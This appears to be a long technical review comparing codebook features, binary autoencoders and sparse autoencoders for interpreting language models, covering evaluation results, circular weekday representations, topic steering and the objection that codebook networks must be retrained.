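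The saving makes the codes harder to read, however. The code worth 1/4 is active when the feature lies between 1/4 and 1/2 and again when it lies above 3/4, so nobody could name it sensibly without looking at the other codes. Seven codes worth 1/8 each, with more of them active as the feature grows, would be easier to read but could use up seven active places on one feature.

The same concern applies to codes, even though they have no graded strength. Codes 1 and 2 together might mean happiness, and codes 1 and 3 together might mean cars. Tamkin and colleagues think that selection by cosine similarity is too simple to allow such elaborate schemes, and they point out that combinations of directions could hide features in the same way. They have less of an answer to the opposite problem, which they found in their own networks, where several features share one code. Fixing a code's size removes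 the bands of strength but does not stop the code from being active in unrelated contexts.

### Removing the strengths

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that understanding a unit requires knowing when it is active and either explaining how strongly it activates or showing that the strength doesn't matter. The paper tests the second option on small Python-code transformers whose weights are mostly zero. For each of several simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark, the researchers isolated the units the model needs. They forced each unit to take one of two learned values, depending on which side of the midpoint its activation fell, and measured the loss on the task.

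The results were noisy, but two values were often enough. Larger models with the same number of non-zero weights tended to be affected less by the change. Some units that didn't seem reducible to two values were still understandable. One takes three values, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. Tamkin and colleagues warned about this kind of banding, but here the three bands form a single scale of nesting depth. The values of other units increase steadily through the text, which lets the model attend more to recent tokens, and it is hard to see how an on-off unit could do this alone.

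#### Binary TopK units

Quirke and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of discreteness. They trained TopK units on frozen SmolLM2 models, then trained matching units with a strength of exactly 1 when active. Most of their runs used skip-transcoders, but they also trained ordinary SAEs in both graded and binary versions. A skip-transcoder has the same parts as an SAE but predicts an MLP block's output from its input. It also has a linear path from input to output, which is continuous and so can carry graded information past the binary units.

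A unit's score measured how well a language model predicted where the unit would be active, using an explanation the model had written from examples. In the 135-million-parameter model, binary units scored at least as high on average as graded ones at every layer and k tested. However, replacing that model's MLP output with the binary units' reconstruction raised its loss more than using the graded units' reconstruction did.

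Binary units also lost their advantage in interpretability when the researchers weighted each unit by how often it is active. At layer 9, one binary unit with no discernible meaning was active on more than half of all tokens, while no graded unit was active on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information once held in weak activations had moved into such frequently active units. They suggest that some polysemanticity may be impossible to remove, and they do not recommend binary units for most purposes.

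That verdict seems a little harsh on their own data. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, binary units scored higher even after weighting, 0.80 against 0.66 on the test that asks about single tokens, though this was only one training run. Binary units also did well on sparse probing in the smaller model:

| Layer | Graded strengths | Binary | Binary, one unit per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.5 |
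| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 67.6 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 68.7 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 76.8 |

The last column comes from a variant that divides the units into k groups and activates the strongest unit in each, much like a grouped codebook with one active code per group. This variant matched or beat graded strengths at all four layers.

High explanation scores can also mislead. One binary unit had a perfect score as a detector of words meaning "search", yet it was inactive on several uses of "search" in the same examples. These misses didn't lower the score because the test compared active examples with random text, which rarely contains the word.

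#### The Binary Autoencoder

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* describes a design that removes both the strengths and the fixed k. The encoder multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and sets each result to 1 if it is zero or more and to 0 otherwise. The decoder adds the vectors of the active units to a constant vector. Training again needs a substitute gradient for the step, and this design uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve.

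In place of a limit on active units, the loss contains the penalty

−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … )

where pᵢ is the share of a batch of 512 hidden states on which unit i is on. The penalty vanishes for a unit that is always off or always on, and it is largest for one that is on 37% of the time. A further term penalises covariance between units, because separate entropies add up to the joint entropy only if the units are independent. The researchers checked the resulting entropy on artificial data, where each vector was a sum of some of r perpendicular vectors, each included with probability one half. The true entropy is r bits, and the trained autoencoder's estimate was close to it.

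They then compared the method with several SAEs on Llama 3.2 1B, all with four times as many units as the hidden state has dimensions. A language model described what each unit's top examples had in common, and the unit's score is the share of held-out examples that fit the description. The table gives the number of units with a score above zero, followed by the average score of the units in use.

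| Layer | Binary Autoencoder | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,249 (0.42) | 2,614 (0.44) |
| 9 | 3,370 (0.37) | 2,389 (0.45) |
| 11 | 3,882 (0.36) | 2,540 (0.44) |
| 14 | 3,963 (0.32) | 1,900 (0.39) |

From layer 9 on, the Binary Autoencoder found many more units that scored above zero, but that is a low threshold, and its average score was lower at every layer. The researchers attribute the lower average to complex features that are hard to describe in words. The Binary Autoencoder's reconstruction loss was also 1.25 to 2 times that of the TopK SAE, a difference they do not consider significant.

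A unit that is only on or off gives no way to rank its examples, so the evaluation had to reintroduce a form of strength. The researchers ranked units by how unusual their current state is, which gives rare units more weight when they are on. This also keeps very common units out of the rankings, so the method's apparent lack of them is weaker evidence than it seems.

An extension of the method measures what graded strengths are worth. It treats C binary units as the digits of one binary number and uses that number as the strength of a single direction. The number of directions stays the same, while each can take 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. These are the results at layer 11:

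| Levels per direction | Reconstruction loss | Units with a score above zero | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0110 | 3,882 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.0077 | 2,951 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.0070 | 2,170 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 0.0066 | 2,029 | 0.38 |

Going from two levels to four cut the loss by 30%, and the next two doublings cut it by 9% and 6%. In the single-scale example, by contrast, every doubling halved the typical error. Most of the loss here must therefore come from something other than coarse strengths. This agrees with the digit-image experiment of Ayonrinde and colleagues, where about 5 bits per strength were enough.

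The number of interpretable units fell by almost half as the number of activation levels increased. The researchers explain that a binary autoencoder splits a continuous attribute, such as one component of a colour, among several units, which a graded autoencoder can merge. If so, some of the units in the Binary Autoencoder's larger count represent parts of the same scale.

### Strengths in classification and search

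Strengths may matter less for classifying whole texts. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) sums each latent's strength over a text, converts each sum to 1 if it exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, and trains a simple classifier on the results. This classifier did better than ones trained on the hidden states or on word counts. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) retested the same method and found that the binary values did worse than the original sums. Even the binary values depend on strengths, since the usual threshold of 1 is applied to a sum. For example, a latent with a strength of 0.3 on four tokens counts as present, but one with a strength of 0.9 on a single token does not.

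In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) treated latents like words in a search engine. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents and k = 16 on three frozen retrievers, models that turn texts into vectors to match queries with documents. They then ranked documents with BM25, a classical formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the query. BM25 gives rare words more weight, and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before.

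On 15 standard datasets, average ranking quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.415 to 0.474 for the weakest retriever and from 0.521 to 0.526 for a stronger one. It fell from 0.547 to 0.500 for the third, which already compares texts token by token. The largest gain came on LIMIT, a test that Weller and colleagues designed to expose the limits of using one vector per text. There, the share of relevant documents that appeared in the top 20 results rose from 3% to 51% for the weakest retriever, though BM25 on the actual words reaches 95%.

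The method keeps strengths but compresses them heavily. It sums each latent's strength over the document, takes the square root, and puts the result in place of the word count f in BM25. For a document of average length, the default settings give a weight proportional to

9f / (f + 8)

A summed strength of 1 gives a weight of 1, a sum of 16 gives 3, and a sum of 256 gives 6. When Clavié and colleagues replaced BM25 with direct multiplication of the query's and document's strengths, average quality on five datasets fell from 0.582 to 0.381. The drop doesn't show that presence alone would be enough, because BM25 also adjusts for rarity and document length. Adding up strengths worked slightly better than keeping only the largest, and they attribute this to repeated weak activations containing useful evidence.

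### Circles and other shapes

Both views assume a feature lies along a line or at a point, but some features seem to need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. For example, a feature combining latitude and longitude might split into independent parts, and a feature for dog breeds might split into parts that never occur together.

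"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" looks for irreducible features by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and rebuilding hidden states from one group at a time. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year lie in order around circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use such circles to answer questions like "What day is two days from Monday?" In early layers, moving the hidden state to another day's place on the circle and setting everything else to its average changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state.

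If a feature could lie anywhere on a circle of radius 1, four SAE latents pointing in opposite directions along two perpendicular axes would reproduce it exactly, with at most two active at a time. Seven evenly spaced codes, with one active at a time, would have a mean squared error of at least 0.065. But Engels and colleagues expect that an SAE would not learn the four-latent solution, because sparsity favours many latents that each represent part of the circle on their own.

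Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found this kind of fragmentation in practice. They trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and studied features such as colour, temperature and years. The SAEs needed many more latents than the features' shapes have dimensions. Individual latents responded to limited, overlapping regions, and for years, some latents tracked the last digit and others the decade. Real SAEs therefore have the same fault as codebooks, in that they use several units for one scale. Bhalla and colleagues add that changing one such latent may push the hidden state off the curve.

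#### Whether the circle is continuous

Discrete codes would reproduce the circle of weekdays exactly if the model used only seven points on it. Engels and colleagues found no points between neighbouring days in ordinary use. However, phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the hidden state towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift but doubt that it represents time. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused similarly small shifts. When prompts required the model to predict an hour, moving the hidden state halfway to the next day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move outside the plane of the circle, in a direction associated with early or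 late times, changed it by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues then moved the hidden state around the circle at an even speed, starting at layer 2. The model's output changed in steps, barely changing near each day and changing quickly between days. An earlier study had reported smooth changes, which they attribute to its intervening close to the output, where few layers remain to sharpen the differences.

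Uncertainty was graded. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", hidden states stayed near the line from the centre of the circle to one of the two days. As the two days became more equally likely, the hidden states moved inwards, ending 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain. The angle gives the day and the distance from the centre gives the confidence, so at least for this concept, a lower strength means lower confidence. An SAE could represent this with one latent per day, using its strength for the confidence, while a codebook would need several codes for each day. However, weekdays have only seven values, and Gupta and colleagues have not yet run the same tests on a concept that varies continuously, such as colour.

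## Experiments that retrain a network with codebooks inside it

The weekday experiments show how existing models arrange a concept. Training a network with codebooks inside it can change that arrangement, because the hidden states can move to wherever a sum of fixed vectors works well. In a 2023 preprint, Tamkin and colleagues gave figures for three such networks: a small one for an artificial task, a one-layer model trained on children's stories, and a 24-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. The version published at ICML in 2024 adds an experiment on changing the gender of the pronouns a model writes, and its largest network still has 410 million parameters.

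### A task with known features

The artificial task, TokFSM, is to predict the output of a finite-state machine. The machine has 100 two-digit states, each with ten equally likely successors. Each training sequence records 64 states, and every digit is a separate token, so the states 18, 00 and 39 become 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. To predict the next digit, a transformer has to combine two digits into a state, work out which states can follow, and turn those back into digits. The researchers know which features the network needs for this task, which they don't for natural text.

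The network has four layers, four attention heads per layer and 128 dimensions. Randomness in the machine's transitions limits how well the network can do on two of the measures in the table. The choice among ten successors has an entropy of ln 10 = 2.30 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), spread over two digits, so the average loss per digit cannot fall below about 1.15. Even a perfect model's best guess at a state's second digit would be right only about 69% of the time, and its guess at the first digit less often. The last measure is the share of transitions in generated sequences that the machine allows. A perfect network would score 100%, and one that picked states at random would score 10%.

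| Codebooks on | k | Codes per codebook | Loss | Next-digit accuracy | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 1.179 | 46.36% | 96.77% |
| Attention heads | 1 | 2,000 | 1.18 | 46.33% | 96.39% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | 1 | 10,000 | 1.269 | 45.27% | 63.65% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | 4 | 2,000 | 1.204 | 46.04% | 76.32% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | 16 | 20,000 | 1.183 | 46.32% | 91.53% |
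| Heads and MLP blocks | 128 | 20,000 | 1.178 | 46.38% | 95.82% |

Adding codebooks to the attention heads alone barely reduces the network's performance. In this task, the heads only have to bring forward one or two earlier digits, which takes at most 6.6 bits, and one code out of 2,000 can carry about 11 bits.

Adding codebooks to the MLP blocks as well does much more damage at k = 1, where more than a third of the generated transitions are impossible. Next-digit accuracy hardly reflects this damage, because it depends only on the digit that the network rates most probable, while generation also depends on the probabilities of the other digits. The cause seems more likely to be the difficulty of training a network through so many discrete choices than a shortage of codes. A shortage is unlikely because each codebook has 10,000 codes, while the machine has only 100 states and 686 combinations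 of a state and a following digit.

The table does not isolate the effect of k, because the number of codes changes too. Raising k from 1 to 4 increased valid transitions by 13 points even though the codebooks shrank to a fifth of their size, so k clearly matters in that range. The largest gain, 15 points, came between k = 4 and k = 16, but the codebooks also grew tenfold. From k = 16 to k = 128, with codebook size unchanged, the gain was 4 points.

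The network with k = 128 nearly matches the original but is hard to call sparse. Each codebook activates 128 codes, which is as many as the dimensions of an MLP block's output and four times the 32 dimensions of a head's output. Tamkin and colleagues analyzed the network with k = 1 everywhere, which is the easiest to interpret but performs worst on the task.

### What the codes respond to

From the second layer on, the MLP codebooks contain two kinds of codes. State codes activate on the second digit of a particular state. For example, one code in the third layer activates on the 0 that completes state 40. State-plus-digit codes activate on a particular digit when it follows a particular state.

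Some attention codes are puzzling because they respond to every state with the same first digit, such as 51, 52 and 53, although these states have nothing else in common. A later layer might combine this information with something else, or the codes might be a by-product of training. Other codes follow no pattern the researchers could recognise. They also found that one MLP codebook can hold different information at the first and second digits of a state, so they advise caution about claims that a layer "stores" a concept.

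To compare codes with neurons, they treated each state code as a detector for its state. A detector's precision is the share of its activations that are correct, and its recall is the share of true cases it catches. For every code, they set each neuron's threshold to give the same recall as the code, then kept the neuron with the highest precision. The codes averaged 97.1% precision, and the best neurons averaged 70.5%.

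This is a weak baseline, though. The paper's count of 128 neurons per MLP layer matches the length of the MLP's output vector. If the neurons in the test were coordinates of that output, they had no special status, and the neurons in the middle of the MLP would have been a fairer choice. Either way, 128 coordinates are too few for each of the 786 features to have its own. The result is good evidence that codes separate features that share coordinates, but we can't conclude from it whether SAE latents would have separated them equally well.

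### Codes that merge states

The preprint reports many exceptions to the claim, made in a blog post about the work for the Stanford AI Lab, that the network gives almost every state its own code. Tamkin and colleagues call a code pure if it is active for only one state, or for only one combination of a state and a digit. Purity starts very high and declines in later layers. The number of codes in use fits this pattern. The second layer's MLP codebook uses 1,027 codes, enough to give each of the 786 features its own, while the last layer's uses 247, so features there have to share codes.

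Two contexts that shared a code had much more similar next-digit distributions than two random contexts. A bottleneck on prediction should produce this result, since it merges inputs with similar continuations first. The theory should fit best in the last layer, because the last MLP block's output at each position affects only the prediction of the next digit.

A complete merger would leave roughly 200 codes, not far from the 247 in use. In more than 400 of the 686 combinations, only one successor of the state begins with the given digit, so the next digit is certain. Ten codes, one for each possible next digit, would be enough for all of these contexts. The rest of the estimate comes from counting the different next-digit distributions among the remaining combinations and adding the 100 states.

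This agreement is encouraging, but a bottleneck may not be the cause. A transformer computes its prediction from its last hidden state with one matrix, so contexts with similar predictions tend to have similar hidden states there. A codebook that groups similar vectors would merge these contexts even without any limit on information. Garg and colleagues saw a similar effect in CLVQ-VAE, which is not trained to predict labels. On film reviews, it assigned the word "entertainment" to one code in a negative review and to another in a positive one. Of the tokens assigned to the first code, 91% came from negative reviews, and 97% of those assigned to the second came from positive ones. The classifier's hidden states had evidently already separated the two uses. Showing that the bottleneck causes merging in TokFSM would require clustering the original network's hidden states and finding fewer mergers.

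### Swapping one state for another

A code could track a state without affecting the output. To check for this, Tamkin and colleagues replaced the active codes at one token with the codes for a different state, let the rest of the computation run, and looked at the predicted next digit. They averaged the results over 500 random transitions.

Swapping the state codes in the MLP blocks moved the network's prediction almost all the way to its prediction for the other state. Swapping state-plus-digit codes instead made these two predictions nearly identical. Swapping the code in only one MLP layer, or swapping all the attention codes, had a much smaller effect, so the information about the state must be spread over several MLP layers.

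At k = 1, a code is the whole output of its MLP block, so the swap replaces everything the blocks contribute at that token. In an ordinary network, researchers can do much the same by copying the MLP outputs from a run on another input, which Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention. This would probably have worked here too, but codes don't require a second input because a single codebook entry specifies the replacement.

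### Children's stories and Wikipedia

For natural text, the researchers added codebooks to two pretrained models. They trained the first, which has one layer and 21 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by a language model. They trained the second, the 24-layer Pythia 410M, on WikiText-103, a collection of good-quality Wikipedia articles. For a fair comparison, the "no codebooks" baseline in the table is the same model after further training on the same text without codebooks.

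| Text | Model | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | Pretrained, no further training | 1.82 | 56.22% |
| TinyStories | No codebooks | 1.57 | 59.27% |
| TinyStories | Attention codebooks, k = 8 | 1.66 | 57.91% |
| TinyStories | MLP codebook, k = 100 | 1.57 | 59.47% |
| WikiText-103 | No codebooks | 2.41 | 50.52% |
| WikiText-103 | No codebooks, 160 million parameters | 2.72 | 46.75% |
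| WikiText-103 | Attention codebooks, k = 8 | 2.74 | 46.68% |
| WikiText-103 | Attention codebooks, k = 64 | 2.55 | 48.44% |
| WikiText-103 | MLP codebooks, k = 100 | 3.03 | 42.47% |
| WikiText-103 | MLP codebooks in 16 groups, k = 64 each | 2.57 | 48.46% |

In the one-layer model, adding an MLP codebook does not measurably worsen performance. On WikiText-103, attention codebooks with k = 8 raise the loss by 0.33, equivalent to choosing among 15 equally likely tokens instead of 11. The resulting model performs about as well as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters, although it has about four times as many parameters, including its codebooks.

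The two best codebook networks on WikiText-103 add only 0.14 and 0.16 to the loss, but they activate as many codes as there are dimensions, which is 64 for each attention head's output and for each of the 16 pieces of an MLP block's output. As in TokFSM, getting close to the original network's loss means giving up most of the sparsity. Each of these networks also has codebooks on only the attention heads or only the MLP blocks. The TokFSM network got much worse when both had codebooks at k = 1, and the WikiText-103 results don't show how large that effect would be in a bigger model.

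In a short summary of the work, Tamkin and colleagues write that accuracy usually falls by less than 5% even when the information in a vector shrinks by a factor of more than 100. Every network in the table lost less than 5 percentage points except the one with ungrouped MLP codebooks, which lost 8. The factor of more than 100 seems to come from comparing a single head's codebook with a vector of 1,024 numbers. For all 16 heads in a layer at k = 8, the factor is about 11.

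Many codes had meanings a person could recognise. The WikiText-103 model had codes for months after a preposition, names beginning with "B", years in the 2000s and units of area. The TinyStories model had codes for fire, negative emotions and dialogue beginning with "you". Most codes in the one-layer model were understandable, but many in the larger one were not. The paper does not give a percentage for either model.

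#### The regular-expression test

To measure how well codes match simple features, the researchers picked codes in the 24-layer model that seemed to have a clear meaning. For each code, they wrote a regular expression, a search pattern that finds the same feature in text. The pattern for years beginning with 2, for example, is a 2 followed by three more digits. They then compared each code's precision with that of the best neuron at the same recall, as with TokFSM. On average, the codes' precision was over 30% higher.

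The patterns are imperfect, and one for countries misses some countries and spellings, so both sets of scores are probably too low. A more serious problem is that every feature in the test was chosen because a code already matched it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this bias but consider it slight, partly because they searched all the network's neurons for the best competitor. They give the number of neurons as 410 million, which is actually the number of parameters. A model of this shape has about 98,000 MLP neurons, compared with 3.84 million attention codes, so the codes had far more chances to match something simple.

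A balanced test would also start from neurons that look interpretable, write patterns for those, and search for the code that best matches each one. Without this second search, the result shows that some codes are clean detectors, but it gives little evidence on whether codes are generally easier to interpret than neurons.

### Steering towards a topic

Tamkin and colleagues also used codes to change what the models wrote about. They looked for codes active on more than half the tokens of some text, then kept those whose other examples were on the same topic. During generation, they switched these codes on at every token, including those in the prompt.

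Each head always has eight active codes, so adding a topic code means replacing at least one of them. In the milder version, each topic code in a head replaces one active code, starting with the one least similar to the hidden state. In the stronger version, eight copies of one topic code replace all eight. The table gives the share of texts generated by the WikiText-103 model that mentioned the topic.

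| Topic | No steering | Least similar codes replaced | All eight codes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

The milder version was enough to steer the TinyStories model. Mentions of flowers rose from 0% to 90%, and mentions of fire from 2.5% to 100%. The smallest increase was for friends, from 42.5% to 75%. The topic often appeared only many words into the text, where it fitted. Given an opening about a war and steered towards video games, the larger model wrote as if the war were the subject of a game.

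The effects are large, but the measurements are rough. Every rate is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests 40 texts per condition, so a rate of 55% could easily be off by 15 points. A text counted as on topic if it contained a word from a short list. The list for video games was just "game", and the one for football included "player" and "league". Nobody scored the quality of the writing, and the researchers describe many of the steered stories as incoherent.

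They see it as an advantage of codes that users don't have to try different strengths, as users do when adding a direction to a hidden state. The table suggests that users still have to choose a strength. Eight copies of a code add up to a vector eight times as long as one copy, which never occurs in normal use because the eight active codes are always different. Even the milder version can be a strong intervention. The 18 codes for video games are in only four heads, so on average it replaces more than half of the active codes in those heads.

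*Qwen-Scope* steers a model by adding αd to the hidden state, where d is a latent's direction and α is the steering strength, which can be positive or negative. In one case, a Qwen3 model switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt. The researchers ranked the latents by activation strength, found one for Chinese text near the top, and suppressed it. The model then answered in English. This is a single demonstration with no reported success rate, so it cannot show which kind of unit steers better, but it does show that SAE steering can be applied to the original model without retraining.

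### The retraining objection

Tamkin and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to their method, which is that anyone interpreting a codebook network is interpreting a new network. If a company wants to know why its model gave a harmful answer, the codes of a retrained copy can explain only what the copy does. The copy may compute the same answer differently, or not give it at all.

In an ablation study, the researchers put codebooks on the attention heads and varied what they trained to measure how much the retraining matters. The figures for TokFSM measure valid transitions, and the others measure next-token accuracy.

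| What they trained | TinyStories | TokFSM | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, from pretrained weights | 57.91% | 96.39% | 46.16% |
| Whole network, from random weights | 55.67% | 52.35% | 38.53% |
| Codebooks only, to predict the next token | 47.08% | 58.48% | 31.22% |
| Codebooks only, to rebuild the hidden states | 51.73% | 43.44% | 28.35% |

With a frozen model, accuracy on WikiText-103 was 15 to 18 points lower than with retraining. Freezing itself probably accounts for only part of this gap. The researchers did not tune each variant thoroughly, and on TinyStories, codebooks trained to rebuild hidden states oddly predicted the next token better than codebooks trained to predict it. If the frozen models were the original pretrained ones, they also had no further training on the new text, which raised accuracy on TinyStories by 3 points even without codebooks.

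However, the gap is large enough to matter. The original hidden states did not fit into eight codes per head, and retraining changed the network until its hidden states did. Retraining kept some of the original network, since starting from pretrained weights gave better results than starting from random ones on all three tasks, but none of the experiments tested whether a particular code corresponds to something in the original model.

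The objection matters less if the developer is willing to deploy the codebook network itself. The codes then describe the model that people use, although that model is less accurate and generates text more slowly than the original. The objection also matters less to a researcher who wants to know whether a network can do a task with discrete units.

Interpreting a network after training has a problem of its own, which is that the method may miss units that really exist. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests this with a network that has sparse units built in, like a codebook network, but with graded strengths. Each MLP block computes

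y = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

so its output is always a sum of at most K columns of V_out, with weights that cannot be negative. The correct answer is therefore known, and an SAE with the same number of latents, 8,192, could in principle reproduce it exactly. In practice, a transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input, did better than the SAE on every metric. This held in every configuration tested, including two values of K and two other sparsity rules. An SAE thus avoids the retraining objection but gives no guarantee of finding the units that the network uses, even in a network designed to have them.

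### The loss from an SAE in a frozen model

An SAE does have a cost that one can compare, at least loosely, with the accuracy that codebook networks lose. Researchers put the SAE's reconstruction in place of the hidden state while the model runs and measure how much worse its predictions become. They often express the result as the share of the loss recovered:

(L_removed − L_SAE) / (L_removed − L_original)

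L_removed is the loss when the hidden state is removed, usually by setting it to zero. A score of 1 means the SAE does not increase the loss, and a score of 0 means it is no better than removing the hidden state.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports scores from 0.968 to 0.989 for BatchTopK SAEs on Qwen3-8B, with about 65,000 latents and an L0 between 63 and 170. Training on 1% of the data lowered the score only from 0.989 to 0.984 at nearly the same L0.

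Such scores make the damage look smaller than it is, because they compare it with the damage from removing the hidden state, which ruins the model's predictions. If removal raised the loss by 10 nats, a score of 0.984 would mean that the SAE adds 0.16 nats, and a score of 0.968 would mean that it adds 0.32. Attention codebooks on WikiText-103 raised the loss by similar amounts, 0.14 nats at k = 64 and 0.33 at k = 8.

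In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much JumpReLU SAEs changed the loss at every layer of Qwen3-1.7B. SAEs on the residual stream and on MLP outputs generally raised the loss less than SAEs on attention outputs. In the WikiText-103 experiments, codebooks were easier to add to attention heads than to MLP blocks, though the heads in each layer had 16 codebooks in total, while an MLP block had only one unless its codebooks were grouped. The increase in loss from the residual stream and MLP SAEs was small in the first two layers, much larger in the next three, and then gradually smaller towards the end of the model.

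Reconstruction error is a poor substitute for these measurements. He and colleagues found that raising the target L0 from 80 to 160 generally reduced the harm to predictions but made little difference to the variance explained. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested published SAEs on WikiText-103, the same text used for the larger codebook model. One SAE for layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B left 23% of the variance unexplained at an L0 of 38, and another left 19% at an L0 of 76. There is no reliable way to convert these percentages into a loss.

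#### Why the figures do not line up

Comparing the increases in loss would not show which method is better, even if they were measured on the same scale. SAE evaluations normally replace the hidden state at one layer and run the rest of the model as usual. The codebook networks have codebooks in all 24 layers, so later layers receive the combined effect of every earlier codebook, which puts codebooks at a disadvantage in the comparison.

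Other differences favour the codebook networks. They had thousands of training steps to adapt, whereas a frozen model has never been trained to use an SAE's reconstruction. An SAE on the residual stream also replaces all the information the model carries about a token at that point, including its embedding, while codebooks restrict only what one kind of component adds to the stream.

The codebook experiment closest to an SAE evaluation used a frozen WikiText-103 model and trained the codebooks only to reconstruct hidden states. Its low accuracy of 28.35% can't be fairly compared with a score of 0.98, because it reflects codebooks in 24 layers, with k = 8 in each head. A fair comparison would put an SAE and a codebook at the same place in the same frozen model, with the same number of active units, or retrain the model around each.

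McDougall and colleagues gave a few SAEs a second training phase that lies between the two approaches, since it trains the SAE to preserve the model's predictions but leaves the model unchanged. At every step, the method rescales the penalty for changed predictions to the size of the reconstruction error, so that a single setting, β, controls their relative weight. Unlike a retrained network, the resulting SAE can still be read as a description of the original model.

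Inserting the reconstruction is also optional, so someone who only wants to know which latents are active loses no accuracy.

### How large the models are

The codebook networks stop at 410 million parameters. Researchers have since trained SAEs for models many times larger.

| Work | Units | Largest model | Where the units are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | Codes, network retrained | 410 million parameters | All 24 layers |
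| He and colleagues | SAE latents, model frozen | 8 billion | First 9 layers |
| McDougall and colleagues | SAE latents, model frozen | 27 billion | Every layer |
| *Qwen-Scope* | SAE latents, model frozen | 35 billion | All 40 layers |

The largest model in *Qwen-Scope* is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. The largest dense model has 27 billion parameters, about 66 times as many as the largest codebook network.

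Differences in training explain some of this gap. Training an SAE requires only the model's hidden states, and researchers can train the SAE for each layer separately. Training a codebook network requires passing gradients through the entire model with all its codebooks in place. But the codebook experiments needed at most four GPUs, so compute alone does not explain why they stopped at 410 million parameters.

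Accuracy may be the harder problem. With k = 8 on the attention heads, the loss rose by 0.09 in the one-layer model and by 0.33 in the 24-layer one. The two models were trained on different text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it gives no reason to expect a smaller increase in larger models. The larger model also had more codes that nobody could interpret. Tamkin and colleagues suggested larger codebooks as a remedy. Later work such as CLVQ-VAE instead fitted its codebook to an already trained model, which avoids both the loss of accuracy and the objection to retraining.

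## Direct comparisons on the hidden states of frozen models

A codebook fitted to a frozen model can be compared directly with an SAE because both describe the same hidden states. Two studies by the same four researchers have made this comparison, one for VQLC and one for CLVQ-VAE. The codebooks did better in most settings, but the main test favours any method that represents a whole hidden state with one vector.

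### Measuring a unit by removing it

Both studies use three classification datasets. ERASER contains film reviews labelled positive or negative, Jigsaw contains online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and AG News contains news items on four topics. Each training set has between 9,000 and 16,000 texts.

To find out whether a concept matters, the researchers remove its direction v from a hidden state h by orthogonal projection:

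h′ = h − (h · v / |v|²) v

This gives the point closest to h with no component along v. If the model relies on the concept, its prediction should change. Yu and colleagues remove the direction in the last layer, at the token from which the model makes its prediction, and report how much the model's confidence changes on a scale from 0 to 1. Garg and colleagues work a few layers earlier. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a text's label from the hidden state, and report its accuracy after the removal. Lower accuracy means the concept mattered more.

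### VQLC and pretrained SAEs

Yu and colleagues compared VQLC with published SAEs for Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma 3 4B. VQLC gives each hidden state one of 400 codes, while an SAE gives it dozens of latents, so they tried four definitions of the SAE's concept. For two, they grouped tokens that had the same strongest latent, or the same five strongest, and used each group's average hidden state as v. For the other two, they set the strongest latent, or the five strongest, to zero and rebuilt the hidden state from the rest. The table shows the change in confidence.

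| Model and dataset | VQLC | Group average, top latent | Group average, top five | Top latent set to zero | Top five set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AG News | 0.444 | 0.338 | 0.167 | 0.030 | 0.207 |
| Qwen, ERASER | 0.296 | 0.058 | 0.113 | 0.043 | 0.062 |
| Qwen, Jigsaw | 0.304 | 0.093 | 0.183 | 0.103 | 0.327 |
| Gemma, AG News | 0.180 | 0.021 | 0.048 | 0.197 | 0.229 |
| Gemma, ERASER | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
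| Gemma, Jigsaw | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.074 | 0.039 | 0.024 |

The paper's main text gives only the first two columns for Qwen, where VQLC wins every comparison. Across the whole table, an SAE version beats VQLC in 4 of 24 comparisons. In one of those four, Jigsaw on Qwen, removing the VQLC concept still changed more predictions (57%) than removing the five SAE latents (28%).

The SAE's score depends heavily on how the researchers turn latents into a concept. On AG News, the version that scored best on Qwen scored worst on Gemma. This much variation between versions of the same SAE makes it hard to treat any one version's score as the SAE's true score.

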